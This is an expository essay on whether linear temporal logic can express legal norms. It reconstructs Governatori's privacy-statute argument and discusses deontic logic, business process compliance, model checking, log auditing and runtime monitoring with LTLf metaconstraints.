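# The argument that linear temporal logic describes behaviour rather than prescribes it

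## Runs, formulas and norms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system changes over time. Its formulas are true or false of whole sequences of states. Engineers use them to state properties that a program or circuit ought to have, for example that two processes never write to the same file at once. Researchers have also used LTL to represent legal rules, so that a computer can test whether a company's procedures conform to them. Some logicians object that LTL is the wrong language for legal rules, because its formulas describe what happens, while legal rules prescribe what people ought to do.

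Suppose a privacy statute forbids companies to collect personal information without a court order. A company collects nothing on Monday, records a customer's home address without an order on Tuesday, and destroys the record on Wednesday before anyone has read it. The company broke the statute on Tuesday, when the statute applied to it just as it had on Monday. The LTL formula for "the company never collects personal information" is false of this sequence of days. A forecast of "no rain this week" is likewise false of a week with a wet Tuesday, but the rain is not wrongdoing. Can a formula express that the company should not have collected the address, or only that it did?

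The example is a simplified version of a fictional Privacy Act. Guido Governatori, a computer scientist who works on the logic of law, based the Act on Australia's privacy principles in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014). Governatori and Hashmi (2015) used a similar example in *No Time for Compliance* to argue that LTL can give a verdict that conflicts with the legal understanding of the norms. Judging the argument requires knowing how a formula gets its truth value and what kinds of norm the law contains.

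### How a formula gets its truth value

LTL formulas are about the behaviour of a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a relation that gives the possible steps between them, and, for each state, a list of the basic facts true in it. Every state must have at least one possible next state, so a process that finishes stays in its last state for ever.

For the company, let A stand for "the company collects personal information" and B for "the company has destroyed the information unread". Three states are enough:

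- s0, in which neither A nor B is true;
- s1, in which A is true;
- s2, in which B is true.

The company can stay in s0 or move from s0 to s1. From s1 it moves to s2 and stays there. A run, also called a trace, path or fullpath, is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a possible next step from the one before. The events of Monday to Wednesday are the run s0, s1, s2, s2, and so on.

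A formula combines basic facts with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and the temporal operators. Evaluating it requires the tails of a run. The tail σₖ of a run σ is what remains after the first k states, so σ₀ is the run itself. Each tail is also a run, so a formula can be true or false of it.

| Formula | True of a run when | On the run s0, s1, s2, s2, … |
|---|---|---|
| A | A is a fact of the first state | False |
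| X A ("next") | A is true of the tail σ₁ | True: the company collects in s1 |
| F B ("eventually") | B is true of at least one tail | True: B holds from s2 on |
| G ¬A ("always") | ¬A is true of every tail | False, because of s1 |
| ¬B U A ("until") | A is true of some tail σₖ, and ¬B is true of every earlier tail | True, with k = 1 |

In symbols, σ satisfies φ U ψ if and only if there is a k ≥ 0 such that σₖ satisfies ψ and, for every j with 0 ≤ j < k, σⱼ satisfies φ. "Until" therefore requires ψ to hold at some point. A weaker operator, W, drops that requirement, so φ W ψ is also true if φ holds forever. "Eventually" and "always" both include the present moment, and each can be defined from the other, since G φ means the same as ¬F ¬φ.

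The operators nest. G(A → F B) is true of a run if, whenever the company collects information, it destroys the information at that moment or later. The company's run satisfies this formula but not G ¬A.

Governatori extends truth from runs to states in the standard way, counting a formula as true at a state when it is true of every run that starts there. When more than one run starts at a state, a formula and its negation can both fail to be true there, although exactly one of them is true of any single run. At s0, G ¬A is not true because the company collects on some runs, and its negation, F A, is not true because on one run the company stays in s0 for ever and never collects. At s2, G ¬A is true despite the collection on Tuesday, because the company does no collecting from then on and G and F do not take earlier states into account.

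To test a whole system, one usually picks a starting state and checks whether every run from it satisfies the formula. Model checkers do this automatically. Given the company's transition system and G ¬A, a model checker finds that the formula fails and returns a counterexample, such as the run through s1. Governatori's transition systems have no designated starting state, and in his example he checks the formulas at every state. The choice between checking from a starting state and checking at every state hardly matters for a formula that begins with G, since if it is true at the start, it is true at every state the system can reach from there. But if the company could not stay in s0, F A would be true at s0 and false at s2, so the choice does matter for F.

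Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, allow finite runs as well as infinite ones, which suits procedures that come to an end. Because a finite run has a last state, they need two versions of "next". In that state, the ordinary version is false because nothing follows, while a weaker version is trivially true.

### Kinds of norm

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission addressed to someone who may fail to follow it. Deontic logic, which deals with these notions, writes "p is obligatory" as O p. For example, Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code of 2012 obliges suppliers to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) defines a prohibition as an obligation not to do something,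 so the ban on collecting personal information is O ¬A, where A stands for collecting it.

Permission can be weak or strong. An act is weakly permitted if there is no obligation to the contrary. A strong permission is explicit and makes an exception to an obligation or prohibition. Soldà and colleagues give the example of parking, where an explicit permission to park guarantees that there is no prohibition, a much stronger guarantee than a lack of evidence for one. The court order in the Privacy Act gives a strong permission, because the ban would apply without it.

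Neufeld and colleagues show how weak and strong permission work with a pair of rules that fit the privacy case well. The first rule forbids collection by anyone who falls under the Act. It is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Someone outside the Act has a weak permission to collect if no other rule forbids it. The second rule's only effect is to block the first when there is a court order, so a company with an order has a strong permission. The company has no duty to collect; that would require a third rule with priority over the ban. If the ban were strict instead of defeasible, the order would change nothing.

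A violation occurs when an obligation or prohibition is in force but not fulfilled. Neufeld and colleagues write it O p ∧ ¬p. The company is in violation on Tuesday, when O ¬A and A are both true. This conjunction is not contradictory, and Governatori takes that to be the important difference between norms and other constraints, because people can break a norm without breaking the system it belongs to.

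Obligations also differ in how they relate to time. The content of a maintenance obligation must hold at every moment while the obligation is in force. Under the telecommunications code, for example, a supplier must take no credit management action, such as starting to collect the debt, over a disputed amount while a customer's complaint about the bill is under investigation. The content of an achievement obligation must hold at least once while the obligation is in force, as with the duty to acknowledge an email within two working days. A single lapse therefore violates a maintenance obligation, whereas an observer has to wait for the deadline before concluding that an achievement obligation has been violated. Soldà and colleagues add punctual obligations, which the person must fulfil at once; the same code requires a supplier to acknowledge a telephone complaint immediately.

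Laws differ on what happens after a missed deadline. A supplier that doesn't acknowledge the complaint within two days has violated the time limit, and it still has to acknowledge the complaint.

Violating one obligation often triggers another, called a contrary-to-duty obligation. The textbook form pairs O p with "if not p, then O q". In a famous philosophical case, which Soldà and colleagues discuss as the Gentle Murder paradox, an agent must not kill, but if it does kill, it must kill gently. Contracts contain many such obligations. For example, programmers who assign their code to the foundation behind YAWL, a piece of workflow software, sign a deed in which they give certain warranties, and a contributor who breaches them must indemnify the foundation for the resulting losses.

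Governatori finds the textbook form too loose for the Privacy Act. Read literally, "if you collect personal information, you must destroy it" would bind even a company that collected the information under a court order and may be obliged to keep it. The condition has to be the violation: if O ¬A and A, then O B. If the second duty makes good the violation, it is a compensation. Under the Privacy Act, destroying illegally collected information before anyone accesses it is a defence against the charge of illegal collection. The company's run from Monday to Wednesday therefore counts as acceptable, though less than ideal. Governatori notes that not every response to a violation has this effect. In the gentle murderer example, killing gently presumably doesn't make good the murder.

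### Business processes and the turn to LTL

Software engineers came to study these norms through the problem of business process compliance. A business process model is a kind of flowchart of the tasks an organisation performs to get something done, with branches for choices. In a bank's procedure for granting loans, for example, one employee checks whether the customer's banking privileges are suspended, another checks the customer's creditworthiness, and a manager evaluates the risk and signs. The customer then has seven days to return the signed contract before the system closes the application. For loans above one million euros, a supervisor takes over some of the clerk's tasks. Each path through the chart, together with a record of which facts are true after each task, is a run.

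A process complies with a regulation if carrying it out does not violate the regulation's norms. This can mean that every run is free of violations or only that at least one is, and either version can also accept runs whose violations are compensated. In *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues describe compliance as a link between two domains. The legal domain is prescriptive and lays down which actions are legitimate, while the process domain is more descriptive and details how an organisation carries out its work. Checking compliance requires bringing the two together, so a single language for both is attractive.

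After Enron and other corporate scandals, governments passed laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States, and companies faced fines or prosecution if their internal controls fell short. Hashmi and colleagues reviewed 79 papers from 2000 to 2015 and sorted them by when the checking takes place. Of these, 28% dealt with checking a process at the design stage, 32% while it runs, and 10% in audits afterwards; the rest took an organisational view or combined several strategies. Ly, Maggi and colleagues (2015) use the same three stages, and add that monitoring a running process may allow a company to predict violations as well as detect them. At the design stage no one has yet done anything wrong, so the checker works through possible runs, which is what model checkers were built to do.

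Researchers turned to LTL mainly because of model checking. By the 2000s it was a mature technology with large industrial applications, and in 2007 Edmund Clarke, E. Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the Turing Award for helping to develop it. The tools for deontic logic had no comparable record. Governatori suggests that the success of model checking could explain why temporal logic was revived as a language for norms, a proposal that philosophers had debated decades earlier.

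The other attraction is an apparent match between operators and norms. G requires something to hold at every moment, as a maintenance obligation does, and F requires it to hold at least once, as an achievement obligation does. "Until" (U) and "weak until" (W) are a closer fit for obligations that last only for a time. One could write the rule about disputed bills as G(dispute → (¬credit-action W resolved)), which means that after a dispute arises, there is no credit action unless and until someone resolves it. The rule about emails becomes G(complaint → (¬deadline U acknowledged)), where "deadline" is true at the last moment at which an acknowledgement is still in time. F alone would not be enough, since it is true however late the acknowledgement comes. Both formulas pick out the right runs in simple cases, which leaves open whether they mean what the code means.

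Few compliance officers can write such formulas, and several groups have built pattern languages to spare them the trouble. One is the Compliance Request Language (CRL), which *Formalizing and applying compliance patterns for business process compliance* presents as part of a larger framework for managing compliance. The user chooses a pattern with an English name and fills in tasks or conditions, and software translates the result into LTL:

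- "P isAbsent" becomes G ¬P;
- "P Exists" becomes F P;
- "P LeadsTo Q" becomes G(P → F Q);
- "P Precedes Q" becomes ¬Q W P.

Of the company's run, "A isAbsent" is false, while "B Exists" and "A LeadsTo B" are both true.

CRL took many of its basic patterns from an older catalogue by the computer scientist Matthew Dwyer and others, which software engineers use for programs and circuits that have nothing to do with law. The catalogue's page *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* also gives each pattern a scope. For example, "P is absent before R" becomes F R → (¬P U R), so any run where R never happens satisfies the formula. CRL's designers added patterns for time limits, compensation and the division of tasks among staff. In the loan procedure, they could require that the checks on banking privileges and creditworthiness fall to different roles, and a model checker can verify this from the design.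 It cannot establish whether two different people will do the work until the bank has assigned them.

After the translation, the model checker SPIN checks whether the process satisfies each formula. A compliance officer who selects "isAbsent" for the collection of personal information never has to look at the formula G ¬A, and so never has to ask whether "this does not happen" adequately translates "this is forbidden".

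## The argument, premise by premise

"This does not happen" and "this is forbidden" differ in meaning, but that alone does not make LTL the wrong language for norms. The objection has to identify something about norms that a formula cannot capture. One can set it out like this:

1. People can violate a norm while the system they belong to carries on and the norm stays in force.
2. An LTL formula offered as a statement of the norm is false of every run that violates the norm.
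3. The formula is part of the description of the system.
4. If part of a system's description is false of a run, that run is impossible for the system.
5. So the formula rules out the violating run as impossible, and cannot express that a run which does happen is wrong.

In the privacy case, the company collects an address on Tuesday. On Wednesday it is still in business and the Act still binds it. If G ¬A were part of the description of the company, it could not have collected the address. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them, and the third is the easiest to doubt.

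### How much of the argument is Governatori's

The first premise, which comes from Governatori, is that norms differ from other constraints because "violations do not result in inconsistencies". In his conjunction of O ¬A and A, the prohibition is still in force when it is violated. On his account, obligations and prohibitions define what is legal and illegal in a system, and a violation means that the system has reached an illegal state.

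He does not state the second premise in general, although it is obvious for G ¬A. The third comes from his introduction, where he represents both the behaviour of a process and the constraints on it as temporal formulas and counts the process as compliant if all these formulas are consistent. The fourth only states what it means to describe a system completely.

The conclusion is a reconstruction, since Governatori does not argue in terms of describing and prescribing. His title, *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, comes close, because "thou shalt" is a command and "you will" can be a forecast. Hashmi and colleagues do use those terms, but for law and business processes, not logics. In *Evaluating Business Process Compliance Management Frameworks*, a doctoral thesis that Governatori supervised, Hashmi (2015) objects that temporal logic has no conceptual correspondence to the legal domain. This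 objection is broader and does not identify which feature of the logic is responsible.

### A ban that lapses when someone breaks it

Rules that apply because of a violation cause G the most trouble. To state the Privacy Act's compensation rule, a translator needs a formula for "if A is forbidden and A happens, then B is due". Governatori first tries

(G ¬A ∧ A) → G B.

The condition of this formula, G ¬A ∧ A, can never be true. G covers the present moment, so G ¬A requires that the company is not collecting addresses now, while A requires that it is. Since a conditional with a false condition counts as true, the whole formula is true of every run and the duty to compensate never arises, even for a company that collects addresses daily and never destroys one.

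The second half of the formula is wrong too. G B requires B to hold from the moment of collection onwards, so the company would have to destroy the information as soon as it was collected. The Act only requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it. F B would be closer, but Governatori had already used F for permissions.

The contradiction has a simple source, which becomes visible if one reads G ¬A as "the ban is in force" and follows the company through the week:

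| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company collects information | No | Yes | No |
| The Act forbids it to do so | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G ¬A | False | False | True |

On this reading, the ban is not in force on Monday, because the company is going to collect an address on Tuesday. It comes into force on Wednesday, once the company has stopped. A company that never stopped collecting would never be under the ban. Whether G ¬A is true on a given day depends on what the company does from that day on, whereas whether the ban is in force depends on what the legislature enacted and whether a court has made an exception.

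Excluding the present moment from G would remove the contradiction but would not solve the problem. "The company never collects after today" is compatible with "the company collects today", but the company cannot break a ban today if the ban starts tomorrow.

Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, avoids the contradiction by evaluating obligations in ideal alternatives to a state instead of along the run. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, by Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, gives the usual definition, on which O φ is true in a state if φ is true in all of that state's ideal alternatives. Every state has at least one ideal alternative, but the state need not be ideal itself. If the company collects an address on Tuesday but does not in any of the ideal alternatives to Tuesday, O ¬A and A are both true on Tuesday. So O φ does not imply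 φ, whereas G φ in LTL always does. If O φ did imply φ, no obligation could be violated.

This success does not extend to every duty that arises from a violation. Meyer and colleagues give an example with four statements about a computer system:

- there should be no error;
- if there is no error, there should be no warning;
- if there is an error, there should be a warning;
- there is an error.

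There is nothing odd about a system with these rules, but in the usual formalisation the first two statements imply an obligation not to give a warning, and the last two imply an obligation to give one. Standard deontic logic does not allow both. Meyer and colleagues consider this family of paradoxes the only harmful one in deontic logic. So O is clearly better than G at representing a violation, but its advantage in representing what should follow the violation is much less clear.

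The contradiction in G also affects practical tools. Hashmi examined the Compliance Request Language, whose "Else" pattern lets a user state a rule and what must happen if someone breaks it. He applied the pattern to the ban on collecting personal information and its compensation. The resulting LTL formula requires that, from some moment on, the company never collects information and also that it collects information after that moment. No run can satisfy this, so a model checker would reject every process, including one in which nobody collects anything. Governatori's conditional had the opposite defect of accepting every process.

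Governatori does not give up on LTL at this point. He replaces the conditional with a new operator, written ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true of a run if the company never collects information, or if it collects some and B is true at that moment or later. Hashmi shows how to write nearly the same condition with the ordinary operators:

G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B).

This formula is true of the company's run, because the company collects the address on Tuesday and has destroyed it by Wednesday. Governatori remarks that LTL seems well suited to the task. The formula is also an exception to the second premise as stated, because it is true of a run that breaks the ban and then makes up for it. But it avoids the contradiction only because it omits the claim that the ban is in force on Tuesday. It lists two acceptable courses of events, and a reader who did not know the Act could not tell from the formula that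 the second involves a breach.

### Two tests of compliance

Whether the third premise is true depends on how the checker uses the norm's formula, and Governatori describes two procedures. In his introduction, a process complies if the formulas for its behaviour and for the norms are jointly consistent. In his worked example, it complies if the transition system is a model of the norms' formulas, meaning that they are true at every state.

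Suppose P is a formula true of exactly the company's runs from s0, the state in which it has collected nothing. P and G ¬A are consistent, because both are true of the run on which the company stays in s0 forever. But adding G ¬A to P removes all the other runs, on which the company collects information at some point. The result describes a company that never collects information, which is different from describing a company that is not allowed to.

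If one also adds F A, meaning that the company collects information at some point, the three formulas contradict one another. Under the consistency test, this contradiction is the only possible sign of a violation. But adding F A to the description of a company with no means of collecting information would produce the same contradiction. The test therefore cannot distinguish what the company must not do from what it cannot do, which is the argument's conclusion.

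Consistency is also a weak standard of compliance, since one lawful run is enough to meet it. P and G ¬A are consistent even though the company collects information without an order on every run but one. This result would not help an auditor who wanted assurance that the company could not break the law.

The worked example defines the transition system first, without using the norms. If the company's run includes a collection on Tuesday, G ¬A is false of that run, but it is still a run of the system. There is no contradiction in this, just as there is none in a rainy week for which the forecast was dry. Because the formula is not part of the system's description, the third premise is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

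Hashmi also uses this second test. He reduces compliance to whether a model encoding a run of the process satisfies the formulas encoding the norms. In the abstract of their joint paper, Governatori and Hashmi ask whether the specifications of a process are "compatible" with the norms, a word that fits either test.

Governatori conflates the two tests at one point. In his example, a company illegally collects both personal and medical information and then destroys the personal information. This run satisfies all his formulas, and he explains the formal verdict by saying that the course of action "does not result in a contradiction, so no illegal action is performed". That inference makes sense only if violations show up as contradictions, which he denied at the start.

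The example also fails to illustrate the argument from impossibility. That argument is about formulas that exclude a violating run, whereas the formulas in the example are true of a run that lawyers consider illegal. A better set of formulas might exclude that run, but whether one exists is a separate question from whether formulas can only describe.

Moving to the satisfaction test does not remove every difficulty. The compensation rule with G ¬A ∧ A as its condition is just as useless as before, because the contradiction lies within the formula. To avoid it, a translator can replace the violation with the facts that constitute it. Let C stand for "a court order authorises the collection". The formula

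G((A ∧ ¬C) → F B)

is true of a run if every unauthorised collection leads to destruction at that moment or later. Its condition is true on Tuesday, so the requirement to destroy the information does arise. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, use a formula of this kind in their reply to Governatori. It works because a person has read the Act and worked out that collection without a court order is a violation. The formula contains the result of that legal reasoning but not the reasoning itself. A translator can accept this for a short Act, where it takes a minute to work out what counts as a violation. In a long statute with exceptions to exceptions, that may be most of the work.

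### Constraints that can and cannot be broken

Database designers faced the same choice about where to put a constraint long before the dispute over business processes. Meyer and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft constraints on the people and things a database describes. It is a hard constraint that a person's age never decreases, or that an employment contract eventually ends, and temporal logic can specify both. Soft constraints are desirable, but people can break them. For example, an employee's salary should never decrease, a borrower should return a library book within three weeks, and a bank account should not fall below zero.

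The difference matters when the data conflict with the constraint. If a personnel database shows that an employee's age has gone from 42 to 41, someone has made a data entry error, but if her salary has gone from 42,000 to 41,000, the entry may be correct and the employer at fault. A database that rejected the new salary would hide the breach. Meyer and colleagues therefore hold that designers must not build soft constraints into the system as properties that its data always have. The system has to be able to record a violation and flag it as one, so they turn to deontic logic.

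Their distinction makes the third premise precise. Under the consistency test, the ban on collecting personal information acts as a hard constraint, and the checker treats an illegal collection the same way the database treats a decrease in someone's age. Governatori is right to object to this treatment.

But the distinction does not show that every temporal formula is a hard constraint. "Age never decreases" and "salary never decreases" have the same logical form, and a translator would use G for both. Neither formula determines whether a conflict is a reason to correct the data or to reproach the employer. Meyer and colleagues mention that some researchers treat even ordinary database constraints as soft, meaning that the database should ideally satisfy them and designers can specify how to repair it when it does not. The same constraint can therefore be hard in one design and soft in another,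 depending on how the designers handle violations.

This point helps both sides. Critics of LTL can say that if a norm and a fact about ageing have the same formula, the formula leaves out whatever makes the norm a norm. Defenders can reply that the missing part may lie in how people use the formula, and that a language for norms need not contain everything that makes a sentence a norm.

### Three possible conclusions

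Even a successful version of the argument could establish claims of very different strength:

- **This translation fails.** Using G for obligations and F for permissions gives wrong results.
- **No LTL operator behaves as an obligation.** However one builds a formula out of φ, it will not have the logical properties of O φ.
- **LTL has no use in stating norms.** No choice of formulas would make it a suitable language for the task.

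Governatori claims only that his example shows one particular formalisation to be unsuitable, not that LTL cannot represent the scenario. Alechina and colleagues agree that the formalisation fails and add that this was to be expected, since "permitted" plainly does not mean "will eventually happen". They replied because other researchers were citing his paper as an argument against using temporal logic for norms at all.

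The second conclusion needs a general proof. The week with the illegal Tuesday shows that G does not behave as an obligation, but a translator could still try "until", "next" or some long combination of operators. LTL has infinitely many formulas, so they cannot be excluded one at a time.

In the abstract of a later talk, Governatori also defends something close to the third conclusion, arguing that temporal logic is not suitable for modelling real norms because it either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or produces outcomes that conflict with the law. This claim does not follow from the second conclusion, because a formula that does not behave like O might still be true of exactly the runs that comply. Similarly, a list of banned books is not an obligation, but a customs officer can use it to find the books that break the ban.

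Evidence from existing software does not settle the matter either. Hashmi compared seven compliance frameworks on ten features, including maintenance obligations, permissions and compensation. He describes three of them as based on LTL. Of these, DECLARE supports two features, BPMN-Q three and COMPAS five. The Process Compliance Language, a framework that combines defeasible and deontic logic, supports all ten. Hashmi attributes the gaps mainly to the formal languages, but he allows that a framework's designers may not have considered a feature.

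The differences between the three LTL frameworks suggest that Hashmi is right to allow for this. If LTL can support five of the features in COMPAS, something other than LTL must limit DECLARE to two. Hashmi also writes LTL formulas for obligations with a starting condition τ and a deadline δ. His formula for a maintenance obligation, G(τ → (φ U δ)), requires φ to hold from the start until the deadline. His formula for an achievement obligation, G(τ → ¬(¬φ U δ)), is false if φ never holds between the start and the deadline. These formulas don't express what makes a missed deadline wrong, but they do distinguish runs with a missed deadline from runs without one.

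## Checking a system against a formula

Engineers ordinarily use LTL to test whether a system satisfies a formula, which does not fit the third premise, that the formula is part of the system's description. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, call satisfaction a "compliance evaluator" because it separates the runs that comply with a rule from those that do not. In the abstract of a talk, Governatori similarly calls business process compliance a special form of verification, with the specification of the process on one side and that of the norms on the other.

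The procedure that model checkers follow would make no sense if a run that falsifies the formula were impossible for the system.

### How a model checker finds a violation

Suppose that a telephone company has a simple procedure for emailed complaints. When a complaint arrives, a clerk either acknowledges it or closes the file without replying. Three states are enough:

- c, in which a complaint arrives;
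- a, in which the clerk has acknowledged it;
- d, in which the clerk has closed the file without replying.

The process moves from c to either a or d and then stays there, so it has exactly two runs from c: c, a, a, a, … and c, d, d, d, …. If we leave out the time limit for now, the rule is G(complaint → F acknowledged). Only the first run satisfies it.

Anyone can see this by looking at the two runs. A realistic process has infinitely many runs, so a model checker works indirectly, in four steps.

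1. **Negate the formula.** The negation is equivalent to F(complaint ∧ G ¬acknowledged), which is true of a run if at some point a complaint arrives and nobody acknowledges it then or later. The runs that satisfy the negation are exactly those that break the rule.

2. **Build an automaton for the negation.** An automaton is a simple machine that reads a run one state at a time. This one has two positions, Waiting and Alarm. It starts in Waiting, where it can read any state and stay put. When it reads a state with a complaint and no acknowledgement, it may also move to Alarm. In Alarm it can only read states without an acknowledgement, and if it meets one with an acknowledgement, that attempt fails. The automaton accepts a run if at least one way of reading it puts the machine in Alarm infinitely often. Moving to Alarm is in effect a guess that no acknowledgement will ever come.

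3. **Combine the automaton with the process.** The model checker forms pairs of a process state and the automaton's position after reading it. A pair has a next pair only if both the process and the automaton can make the move.

| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| c, Waiting | a, Waiting; d, Waiting |
| c, Alarm | d, Alarm |
| a, Waiting | a, Waiting |
| d, Waiting | d, Waiting |
| d, Alarm | d, Alarm |

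4. **Search for an accepted run.** The model checker looks for a loop that it can reach from the start and that passes through Alarm. Here it finds one, from "c, Alarm" to "d, Alarm" and then round and round. Removing the automaton's positions leaves the run c, d, d, d, …, which is the counterexample. The run through a yields no such loop, because the automaton either stays in Waiting or fails when it reads the acknowledgement.

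If there is no such loop, every run of the process satisfies the rule. The search always ends, because there are finitely many pairs.

The rule never restricts what the process can do. The model checker combines the process with the negation of the rule and finds a counterexample only if the two have a run in common. If the rule made the run through d impossible, the checker would find nothing and every process would pass. By contrast, this process would pass the consistency test, because the clerk might acknowledge the complaint.

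After the check, the process still contains the step from c to d. The company can remove the step or train its clerks better. It might also discover that clerks close a file without replying only when the customer has withdrawn the complaint, and decide the formula needs an exception.

A model checker can test one process against conflicting rules. Suppose one country requires a company to keep its customer records and another requires it to destroy them. The two formulas cannot both describe the company accurately, but both can serve as standards for it. The model checker reports whether the process satisfies each formula, and the company learns that it cannot satisfy both.

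### Auditing what has already happened

A counterexample is a run that the system could produce. Auditors deal with runs that people have produced, which a company's software records in an event log. Chesani and colleagues mean this second case when they speak of compliance, since they assume that the checker knows nothing about the system except the recorded events. They count it as an advantage of LTL that people can use the same formula to check a design beforehand and a record afterwards.

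The claim that a formula describes behaviour rather than prescribing it is hardest to maintain when the formula is checked against a log. A run that violates the formula has already happened, so it is possible, yet the auditor keeps using the formula that the run falsifies. The verdict "false" does not show what went wrong. In *Diagnostic Information for Compliance Checking of Temporal Compliance Requirements*, Ramezani, Fahland and colleagues get a more detailed answer by aligning the recorded run with the most similar admissible run. They state their rules as Petri nets, a type of process diagram, but the idea needs only a set of admissible runs, which an LTL formula can also define.

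The paper's worked example uses letters for the tasks, but one can read it as an inspector's schedule. The inspector must register at hour 1, give notice at hour 4, inspect once between hours 1.1 and 7, and report exactly ten hours after the inspection. The log shows a registration at hour 1, inspections at hours 3 and 7, and a report at hour 12, but no notice.

The software pairs events in the log with events in an admissible run. An event in the log without a partner is surplus, and an event in the admissible run without a partner is missing. Partners can also differ in their timing. Ramezani and colleagues assign a cost of 10 to each surplus or missing event, 3 to a mistimed inspection and 1 to a mistimed report, and compare three diagnoses:

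| Diagnosis | Cost |
|---|---|
| The first inspection should have been at hour 2, the second was surplus, and the notice was missing | 23 |
| Both inspections were surplus, and the notice and an inspection at hour 2 were missing | 40 |
| The first inspection was surplus, the notice was missing, and the report should have been at hour 17 | 21 |

With these costs, the third diagnosis is the best. But if a mistimed inspection cost 1 and a mistimed report cost 3, the first would be best, with a cost of 21 against 23. Under the rules, the run is not compliant, but the costs determine which event counts as the mistake. Ramezani and colleagues suggest setting the costs according to how often each deviation occurs, so that the method finds the most probable compliant run. That is a sensible way to reconstruct what the inspector was probably trying to do, but it doesn't measure how serious the breach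 was, because a frequent deviation can be a grave one.

### Monitoring a run that has not finished

A monitor checks a run in progress. It has a record only of what has happened so far, and often has no model of the system. For example, a company cannot certify in advance how customers will use its online service, but it can log what they do and check the log as it grows.

This means the monitor can establish less than the model checker. In the complaints procedure, the model checker could show that no acknowledgement would come after d, because the transition system contains no step out of d. A monitor that has only recorded c, d, d cannot rule out an acknowledgement in the next state. It therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided", besides "satisfied" and "violated".

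De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, divide the undecided cases in two. They use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, since a business process normally ends at some point, even if nobody knows when. Their monitors give one of four verdicts on a formula:

- permanently satisfied, if the run so far satisfies the formula and so does every continuation;
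- temporarily satisfied, if the run so far satisfies it but some continuation does not;
- temporarily violated, if the run so far does not satisfy it but some continuation does;
- permanently violated, if neither the run so far nor any continuation satisfies it.

In the privacy case, the company collects an address on Tuesday (A) and has destroyed it by Wednesday (B). The verdicts on three formulas develop as follows:

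| Formula | After Monday | After Tuesday | After Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬A | Temporarily satisfied | Permanently violated | Permanently violated |
| F B | Temporarily violated | Temporarily violated | Permanently satisfied |
| G(A → F B) | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily violated | Temporarily satisfied |

The last formula remains undecided on Wednesday because the company could still collect another address and keep it.

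The label "temporarily violated" is misleading for anyone thinking about norms. After Monday, F B has this status only because the company has not yet destroyed anything. If F B expressed a duty, that duty would be pending, and nobody would have violated it yet.

Without a deadline, F B can never become permanently violated while the run is unfinished. Any unfinished run in which B has not occurred, however long, can be extended by one more state in which B is true. The extended run satisfies F B, so a verdict of violation on the shorter run could not have been final. If the process ends without B, the monitor can then report a permanent violation. If it goes on forever without B, the formula is false of the infinite run, but no monitor can ever report this.

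Adding a deadline removes the problem with F. If the deadline in ¬deadline U acknowledged comes without an acknowledgement, every continuation falsifies the formula, and the monitor immediately reports a permanent violation. The problem is therefore a defect of one translation, which a translator can repair within LTL.

Combining several rules in one formula creates a different problem. Chesani and colleagues check a run against the conjunction of all the rules in a regulation, but this can hide the fact that a violation comes from a conflict between rules. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a booking service where a customer who pays must later collect a ticket, and no customer may both collect a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. Each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation satisfies both, because collecting the ticket would break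 the second rule and not collecting it would break the first. A monitor for the conjunction therefore reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels, even though neither rule has been permanently violated.

This is valuable as an early warning but would be premature as a legal finding, since the customer has not yet broken either rule and may still choose which one to break. A separate monitor for each rule records which one the customer eventually breaks.

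### Rules triggered by a violation

Monitoring verdicts also avoid the contradiction in G ¬A ∧ A, the condition meant to express a breach of the ban. A run can satisfy the condition "the run so far permanently violates G ¬A", and the company's run does so from Tuesday onwards.

De Giacomo and colleagues use conditions of this kind in what they call metaconstraints, which are rules about the monitoring status of other rules. One of their examples forbids the booking service to hand over a ticket while a customer has paid but not accepted the terms, that is, while the rule "whoever pays must accept the terms" is temporarily violated. Another type covers compensation. If φ is the original rule and ψ the compensating one, the simplest version is

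[φ is permanently violated] → ψ.

This is too lenient, because ψ could come true before anyone breaks φ. A second version requires ψ to hold after φ is permanently violated. In the booking service, a customer who has both collected a ticket and cancelled must then return the ticket. De Giacomo and colleagues present this as a temporal variant of a contrary-to-duty obligation.

For the Privacy Act, φ is G ¬A and ψ is F B. Expanding the second version according to their definitions gives a formula equivalent to

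G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ X F B).

This is the formula that Hashmi wrote by hand, except for the X, which requires the destruction to come later than the collection. A general method thus turns a ban and its compensation into a usable formula.

But the method has a weakness that bears on the first premise of the argument. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that monitoring can stop once a permanent violation occurs, because that verdict is final. The ban, however, remains in force. Suppose that on Thursday the company collects a second address and keeps it, so that B is no longer true. The company has violated the ban again, but the formula is still true of the run because the company destroyed the first address after collecting it. To catch the second violation, a translator has to attach the compensation to every collection, as in G(A → X F B). LTL can express that, but the verdict "permanently violated"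 does not by itself show a translator that this is needed, since a monitor can give that verdict only once.

De Giacomo and colleagues state their metaconstraints in a stronger logic, linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf). It extends LTLf with regular expressions, which describe sequences of steps and how often they repeat. They say they use it because LTLf cannot in general describe the unfinished runs that could still satisfy an LTLf formula. If they were right, a rule triggered by a violation would often need more than LTL.

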